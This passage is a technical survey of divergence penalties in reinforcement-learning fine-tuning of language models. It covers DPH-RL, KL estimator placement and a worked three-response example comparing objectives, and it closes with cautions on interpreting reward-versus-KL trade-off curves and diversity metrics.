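Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, test whether other divergences can stop reasoning models from losing solutions they once had. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training problem from the base model. Problems that the base model solves at least six times out of eight (seven for the stronger Qwen model) form an easier group, and the rest form a harder one. On the harder group, the policy trains for reward with no divergence penalty. On the easier group, it trains without reward to minimise a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, estimated from the base model's stored correct answers.

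With forward KL, the second part is supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, which Li and colleagues call rehearsal. Its optimum on the easier problems is the base model conditioned on being correct, but on the harder problems the objective has no unique target.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries for the Bird dataset and also tested on Spider, which uses different databases. "One answer" means the model always chose the most likely token. The last column gives the average success rate over several attempts at mathematics problems, which were not in the training data. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

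| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

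On Bird, the new penalties gave about the same coverage as reverse KL. They helped much more on unfamiliar databases and almost entirely prevented the loss of mathematical ability. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics itself, average success over several attempts was 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon, compared with 68.0% with reverse KL and 65.4% for the base model.

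These comparisons change more than the divergence. The reverse-KL runs applied the penalty to all the problems and used the policy's own answers, right or wrong, while DPH-RL applied it only to easy problems and used a fixed set of correct answers. The runs with divergences between reverse and forward KL are a fairer test because they kept the DPH-RL split. As the divergence moved towards forward KL, success on Spider with 16 attempts rose from 80.1% to 82.5%, 83.6% and 85.7%. The choice of divergence therefore seems to matter. The strength of the penalty matters too, since raising the weight on the Jensen–Shannon penalty from 0.01 to 0.2 increased the same figure from 80.8% to 84.1%.

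Applying the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem raised it to 90.3%, but accuracy on Bird with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. A related method, *DyJR* (2026), applies a Jensen–Shannon penalty towards the policy's recent correct answers. Its reference changes with the policy, so it preserves recently found answers more than the base model's range of answers.

### Whether the base model's bias survives

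Xiao and colleagues argue that no f-divergence from the base model can remove that model's bias. Their formula multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by a factor that depends on the rewards, so an imbalance in the base model always affects the result.

The formula omits Λ, which cancels only for reverse KL. Without Λ, a forward-KL penalty would favour an answer with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 2. With Λ restored, the paper's conclusion still holds for answers with equal rewards, because they get equal multipliers and so keep the base model's odds under any of these penalties.

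For answers with different rewards, the claim is too strong. In the two-answer example, a forward-KL penalty gives B a probability of about 90% whether its probability under the base model was one in ten or one in a million. Xiao and colleagues also say that an answer with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability under every f-divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues' derivation contradicts this for forward KL, where the optimum can include answers that the base model never gives if their reward is higher than that of all other answers.

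Xiao and colleagues correctly add that other divergences distort preferences even when β is 1 and the base model is neutral, but the size of the distortion depends on the preference and the divergence. A 60:40 preference shifts by no more than half a percentage point under both forward KL and χ², while a 90:10 preference becomes 82:18 under forward KL and 100:0 under χ².

### "Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering"

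Li and colleagues explain their results with the usual rule of thumb that reverse KL is mode-seeking (it settles on a few peaks) and forward KL is mass-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't carry over to KL used as a penalty, because it describes how a model fits a fixed target that it is too limited to match. The optimum of either penalised objective may have one peak or several, depending on β, the rewards and the base model.

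They also prove that maximising reward minus a forward-KL penalty is not the same as minimising a forward KL to any fixed target. If it were, the gradients would have to match, and solving for the target h gives an expression of the form

h(y) = (constant − a·r(y)) · π(y) + b·π_ref(y)

where a and b are constants. The right-hand side contains the policy itself, so h moves as training proceeds. The exception is a constant reward, for which the first term can vanish. Forward-KL training towards a filtered model, as in distributional policy gradient, is a different method and does have a fixed target.

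The argument is correct, but it doesn't undermine the gains from DPH-RL, because the method falls under the exception. It uses no reward term on the easier problems, so the gradient there is a forward-KL gradient.

The two penalties also differ in how strongly they pull the policy back before training reaches the optimum. Suppose the base model picks the digit 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, both earn the same reward, and the policy has drifted to picking 2 with probability 0.001. The optimum under either penalty is the base model's distribution. But the gradient that raises the logit for 2 is 0.199β under forward KL and 0.0055β under reverse KL, about 36 times weaker. The reverse-KL gradient shrinks towards zero as an answer disappears, because the policy hardly ever samples it. Forward KL can therefore preserve answers in a real run even when both penalties have the same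 optimum. Li and colleagues saw something like this with a base model that wrote queries in five styles. After training with a reverse-KL penalty, most outputs had a single style, while forward KL preserved more of the styles.

### When the code optimises a different divergence

Comparisons between forward and reverse KL assume that the software follows the gradient of the divergence it names. Shah and colleagues show that it often doesn't. Developers estimate KL(π‖π_ref) from sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas. Writing ρ for the base model's probability of a token divided by the policy's,

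K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The k1 and k3 estimators both equal the true KL divergence on average. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. But either estimator can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for each token and how often each token appears. Training accounts only for the change in frequency if the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, and only for the change in value if the developer adds it to the loss.

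The table applies their results to the policy that has almost stopped giving the answer 2. The third column is the average push on that answer's logit, divided by β.

| Estimator and place | Gradient on average | Push on the nearly lost answer | Training in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | reverse KL | 0.0055 up | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | none | often unstable |
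| K3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.194 down | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | forward KL, token by token | 0.199 up | stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model, although the penalty is meant to keep it close. When the policy samples the rare answer, ρ is 200 and K3 is about 194, so the answer receives a large penalty and training makes it even rarer. This fits the collapses that Shah and colleagues saw with both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

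GRPO popularised putting the K3 estimator of KL in the loss. For answers one token long, the optimal policy under this loss is the forward-KL solution, β·π_ref/(Λ − r), rather than the exponential formula that researchers usually quote. For longer answers, the K3 term compares the policy's and the reference model's next-token probabilities after text that the policy has written, so it differs from the forward KL between whole responses.

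Shah and colleagues found that putting K1 in the reward gave better accuracy than putting K3 in the loss. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics at β = 0.05, the relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and in a shorter test with Qwen these versions beat K3 in the loss too. A larger β lowered accuracy in both models. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best.

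These results measure average accuracy, but improving it is not the main reason to want a forward KL. The policy trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy, and the one trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the base model in forward KL. Shah and colleagues say neither measurement explains the gap in accuracy. A developer who plans to sample many answers might still prefer K3 in the loss, though Shah and colleagues didn't test this.

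The same problem affects the evidence for DPH-RL. Li and colleagues' reverse-KL baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation, so it probably used K3 in the loss, which gives a token-by-token forward-KL gradient. If so, the main difference between the methods was where the samples came from. If the base model gives an answer 20% of the time and the policy gives it 0.1% of the time, most batches of the policy's own samples won't contain that answer, and it gets a weight of 200 when it does appear. Training on stored samples from the base model reinforces it steadily, because it appears in them much more often.

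## One prompt under every objective

It is hard to isolate the effect of an objective by comparing training runs, because they also differ in their data, software and stopping points. The drink example avoids this problem because it has only three possible responses, so we can calculate each objective's target exactly. As before, the rewards are 1.39 for coffee, 1.79 for tea and 0.69 for nonsense.

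| Target | Coffee | Tea | Nonsense | Average reward | Entropy | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.890 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1.420 | 0.380 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.852 | 0.144 | 0.005 | 1.441 | 0.441 | 0.011 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.866 | 0.000 | 1.738 | 0.393 | 1.617 |
| Preference matching | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 1.474 | 1.011 | 0.946 |
| Conditional matching, κ = 0.05 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.002 | 1.628 | 0.686 | 0.748 |
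| Soft Preference Learning, η = 1, γ = 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.323 | 0.034 | 1.494 | 0.764 | 0.212 |
| Anchored reward (MARA), β = 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.003 | 1.587 | 0.710 | 0.509 |
| Base model filtered for sense | 0.899 | 0.101 | 0 | 1.427 | 0.327 | 0.010 |

Entropy and KL are in nats, and the anchored reward counts both drinks as good. Every row, including the anchored policy's, uses the original reward. Under its own altered reward, which gives extra reward for tea, the anchored policy would average 2.474, but that figure cannot be meaningfully compared with the other rows.

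Among answers that name a drink, tea's share is 60% under both kinds of preference matching, which reproduces people's 60:40 preference for tea. The share is 50% with the anchored reward, 33% with Soft Preference Learning, and 87% or 14% with the KL penalty. The last three columns don't measure how well a policy reproduces that preference.

### Which objective is best on which measures

The KL-penalised target has the highest reward that any policy can have at its KL from the base model. Let π_β be this target and π any other policy. The standard objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π_β), an identity that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also proves for bounded rewards. Writing it out for both policies and subtracting gives

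E_β[r] − E_π[r] = β · (KL(π_β‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)) + β · KL(π‖π_β)

where E_β and E_π are averages over the two policies' responses. If π is no further from the base model than π_β is, neither term on the right can be negative. The other policy therefore can't earn more reward, and it can earn the same only if it is π_β.

If training reaches the optimum and the developer chooses β freely, no alternative objective can achieve higher reward than the KL penalty at the same KL. The next table compares each alternative with the KL-penalised policy that has the same KL.

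| Target | KL | Its reward | Highest possible reward | β that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered for sense | 0.010 | 1.427 | 1.440 | 1.04 |
| Soft Preference Learning | 0.212 | 1.494 | 1.522 | 0.27 |
| Anchored reward | 0.509 | 1.587 | 1.588 | 0.19 |
| Conditional matching | 0.748 | 1.628 | 1.629 | 0.157 |
| Preference matching | 0.946 | 1.474 | 1.658 | 0.14 |

If a policy π has the same KL from the reference model as the KL-penalised policy π_β, its expected reward is lower by exactly β·KL(π‖π_β). A policy with almost the highest reward possible at that KL must therefore be almost the same as π_β. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove this in general in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. Here, conditional matching falls short by 0.0008 in reward, and its KL from π_β is 0.005.

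The same identity gives the total reward gained by training. With the base model as π, it becomes

E_β[r] − E_ref[r] = β · (KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_β))

At β = 0.1, the two divergences are 1.617 and 1.559. β times their sum is 0.318, which matches the difference between the rewards of 1.738 and 1.420 in the first table. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and shows how to estimate the gain in reward from the base model's samples before any training.

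Preference matching is the best objective on a different pair of measures, reward and entropy. Its objective is reward plus entropy, which equals a constant minus KL(π‖π_PM), so

E_PM[r] − E_π[r] = H(π) − H(π_PM) + KL(π‖π_PM)

A policy with at least as much entropy as preference matching therefore can't have more reward. Changing the weight on entropy gives the policy with the highest reward at a different level of entropy. At conditional matching's entropy of 0.686, for example, a weight of about 0.36 raises the reward from 1.63 to 1.66. But the resulting policy writes nonsense 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for conditional matching, because gibberish also increases entropy.

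For reward, entropy and KL together, call a policy undominated if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on another. The undominated policies come from maximising a weighted sum of the three:

a · E[r] + b · H(π) − c · KL(π‖π_ref), with a, b and c at least zero

This works because average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, while entropy and negative KL are concave. A mixture of two policies therefore has the average of their rewards, at least the average of their entropies and at most the average of their KLs. It follows that every optimal trade-off, where no quantity can be improved without worsening another, maximises some weighted sum of reward, entropy and negative KL.

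Replacing KL with cross-entropy minus entropy and dividing by a gives the Soft Preference Learning objective, with η = (b + c)/a and γ = c/a. The two-weight family therefore covers the whole trade-off, including limiting cases where some weights are zero.

Since b can't be negative, η is never smaller than γ in this set. The ratios of 0.9 and 0.95 that Omura and colleagues preferred for some tasks are therefore dominated on these three measures. A developer could still have good reason to use them if sharper answers are better in ways the learned reward doesn't measure.

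With only three responses, Soft Preference Learning's two weights, η and γ, are enough to reproduce the conditional matching and anchored reward targets exactly. It reproduces the conditional matching target with η ≈ 0.249 and γ ≈ 0.139, and the anchored reward target with η ≈ 0.294 and γ ≈ 0.185. Both targets are undominated here, but with thousands of responses, two weights could rarely reproduce either.

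A KL penalty with β ≈ 1.04 gives a policy with the same KL as the filtered model but higher reward (1.440) and entropy (0.438). However, that policy writes nonsense 0.5% of the time, while the filtered model never does. A developer who needs a guarantee against nonsense would choose the filtered model, so comparing only KL, reward and entropy can leave out an important difference.

### A lucky value of β

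At β ≈ 0.157, the KL penalty also gives a 60:40 split on this prompt, with only 0.005% nonsense. The reward is 1.630, the entropy 0.674 and the KL 0.755, so its target is hard to distinguish from conditional matching's on any measure in the table.

To find this value for any pair of answers, let Δ be the reward gap in favour of the preferred answer and b the base model's log-odds against it. The target's log-odds are Δ/β − b, and they match people's preferences when they equal Δ:

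β = Δ / (Δ + b)

For tea and coffee, Δ is 0.405 and b is 2.186, so β is 0.1565. If coffee were only three times as likely as tea under the base model, the right β would be 0.27, and keeping it at 0.157 would give tea an 82% share. If the two were equally likely, the right β would be 1, and 0.157 would give tea 93%.

Sometimes no positive β makes the policy match people's preferences. Suppose the base model answers "tea" nine times as often as "coffee", but people prefer tea by only 1.5 to 1. The policy should recommend tea less often than the base model does, but every positive β raises tea's share above 90%.

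Tuning β can fail even on a single prompt if the prompt has three sensible answers. If water were as popular as coffee but rarer in the base model, a β of 0.157 would still give the right odds of tea to coffee. But the odds of water to coffee would be wrong at every β, because equally rewarded answers keep the odds they had in the base model. Setting β separately for each prompt wouldn't solve this, since one number can't correct several unrelated imbalances.

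### What three responses leave out

Entropy depends much more than KL does on how many ways an answer can be worded. Suppose a policy recommends tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, with nine equally likely wordings for tea and one for coffee. Compared with a single wording for tea, the nine wordings add 0.6 × ln 9, or 1.32 nats, to the policy's entropy, although users get the same recommendations. The KL doesn't change if the base model also divides tea equally among those nine wordings.

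The example also leaves out answer length. In the table, conditional matching has more entropy than the KL penalty with β = 1. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, however, it produced less entropy per token but much longer answers.

The example also assumes that the reward is correct. Suppose a reward model instead gives nonsense an e^r of 20, ten times the correct value.

| Target | Nonsense, original reward | Nonsense, faulty reward |
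|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| Preference matching | 17% | 67% |
| Conditional matching | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 3.4% | 26% |
| Anchored reward | 0.3% | 33% |
| Filtered for sense | 0% | 0% |

The filtered model is safe only because its checker is separate from the reward model. Conditional matching does well because it still applies the full base-model penalty to nonsense, as at β = 1. With β = 0.1, the reward error multiplies the odds of nonsense by 10¹⁰, even though the resulting policy is optimal for the learned reward and KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage depends exponentially on the reward error divided by β. Averaging several reward models reduces the error only if their errors differ, and models fine-tuned from the same base often share errors, which remain in the average.

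Finally, the table assumes perfect optimisation. Training can reduce variety by chance, even when the reward favours no response over another. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples and gives each one a reward of 1. The average update is zero, but they prove that sampling noise lowers the expected entropy, provided that entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along each update. The result also holds if every sample gets a reward of −1, even though common responses are then penalised most. Low entropy after training is therefore weak evidence that the target lacks variety.

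### Reading published trade-off curves

To draw a trade-off curve, researchers usually train with several values of a coefficient and plot each policy's average reward against its KL from the base model. A method looks better if its curve is higher. Since the optimal policies for the KL-penalised objective form the highest possible curve, an alternative that beats a KL-penalised baseline on these axes must have been easier to optimise or better tuned. Such a result can't show that the alternative has a better target.

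Current methods leave plenty of room for better optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest possible curve for a 1-billion-parameter model on summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model on a safety task. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it at every KL tested, even after an extensive search over settings. Best-of-N, which draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit, but at the high-KL end it needed nearly 10,000 responses per prompt, too many for ordinary use. The estimated curve also uses 10,000 samples per prompt, so their estimator can't extend it past a KL of ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

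Training choices can move a curve even when the target stays the same. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) compares several divergences for training a model towards a fixed target. Reverse KL gave high alignment scores and little diversity, forward KL did the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between. Small gaps between curves may also be due to chance. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its method with PPO across a range of KL coefficients and attributes most of the visible differences to noise.

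#### How the policies were matched

The result of a comparison often depends on what the researchers held constant. The next table compares preference matching with three versions of the KL penalty.

| Policy | Reward | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | 1.474 | 1.011 | 0.946 |
| KL penalty, same coefficient (β = 1) | 1.441 | 0.441 | 0.011 |
| KL penalty, same reward (β ≈ 0.44) | 1.474 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
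| KL penalty, same KL (β ≈ 0.14) | 1.658 | 0.635 | 0.946 |

With the same coefficient, preference matching seems better on both reward and entropy, but it has also moved much further from the base model. At equal KL, its reward is much lower. At equal reward, it has nearly twice the entropy but about fifteen times the KL. A fair summary would report all three measures, or hold one fixed and compare the other two.

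Xiao and colleagues compared methods at the same β. Their KLs appear to be per token. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, multiplying them by response length gives about 1 nat per response for the standard method and 18 for conditional matching with κ = 0.3, so the two policies were at very different distances from the base model.

#### How the KL was calculated

Changing the direction of the KL can reverse a comparison. The filtered model in the drink example has a reverse KL of only 0.010 from the base model, but its forward KL is infinite because it never writes nonsense. A plot of reverse KL alone would not have shown some of the lost coverage in the ARMOR experiments by Huang and colleagues.

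Best-of-N curves often use the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N for the KL. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses it and notes that it is an upper bound. In the drink example, keeping the best of eight samples gives a reward of 1.617 at a true KL of 0.678, which is almost the highest reward possible at that KL. The formula gives a KL of 1.204, at which an optimal policy would get a reward of about 1.69, so a near-optimal method would look clearly worse than optimal. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the true KL levels off at ln 2 as the number of samples grows while the formula's value keeps rising.

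*Controlled Decoding* also notes that its plots measure the KL of whole responses, while its method optimises a token-level version. This favours PPO and DPO, which optimise the whole-response KL.

#### What counts as quality and diversity

The vertical axis usually shows a learned reward, so a rising curve may reflect over-optimisation. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge summaries from models at different KLs. Quality improved at first, then declined as the models overfitted the reward. Human raters, or at least a reward model with different errors, therefore need to check the upper end of a reward curve.

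Diversity scores vary even more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt from versions of LLaMA-7B trained by different methods. They averaged three diversity scores, based on sentence embeddings, whether one response logically implies another, and the variety of word sequences. The average was similar for all the methods, but the embedding score alone was generally lower after alignment than after supervised fine-tuning, so an average can hide a loss of the kind of diversity a developer cares about.

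Diversity can be measured by counting groups of answers with the same meaning, so that paraphrases don't count as different answers. By this measure, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found a base version of Llama-3 to be 3.15 times as diverse as the aligned version on a set of user conversations. It also found that the aligned version had 5.95 times the quality of the base version, measured by average reward. The quality ratio is less meaningful, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without changing how the reward model ranks the answers.

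A diversity score can also fall when the text becomes too random. In the Soft Preference Learning experiments, Slocum and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini rated responses as less varied in content at the highest temperatures, while embedding distance and logical disagreement kept rising. Two policies with the same content score may therefore be very different, since one may repeat a few ideas while the other writes text too incoherent for the judge to find distinct ideas in it.
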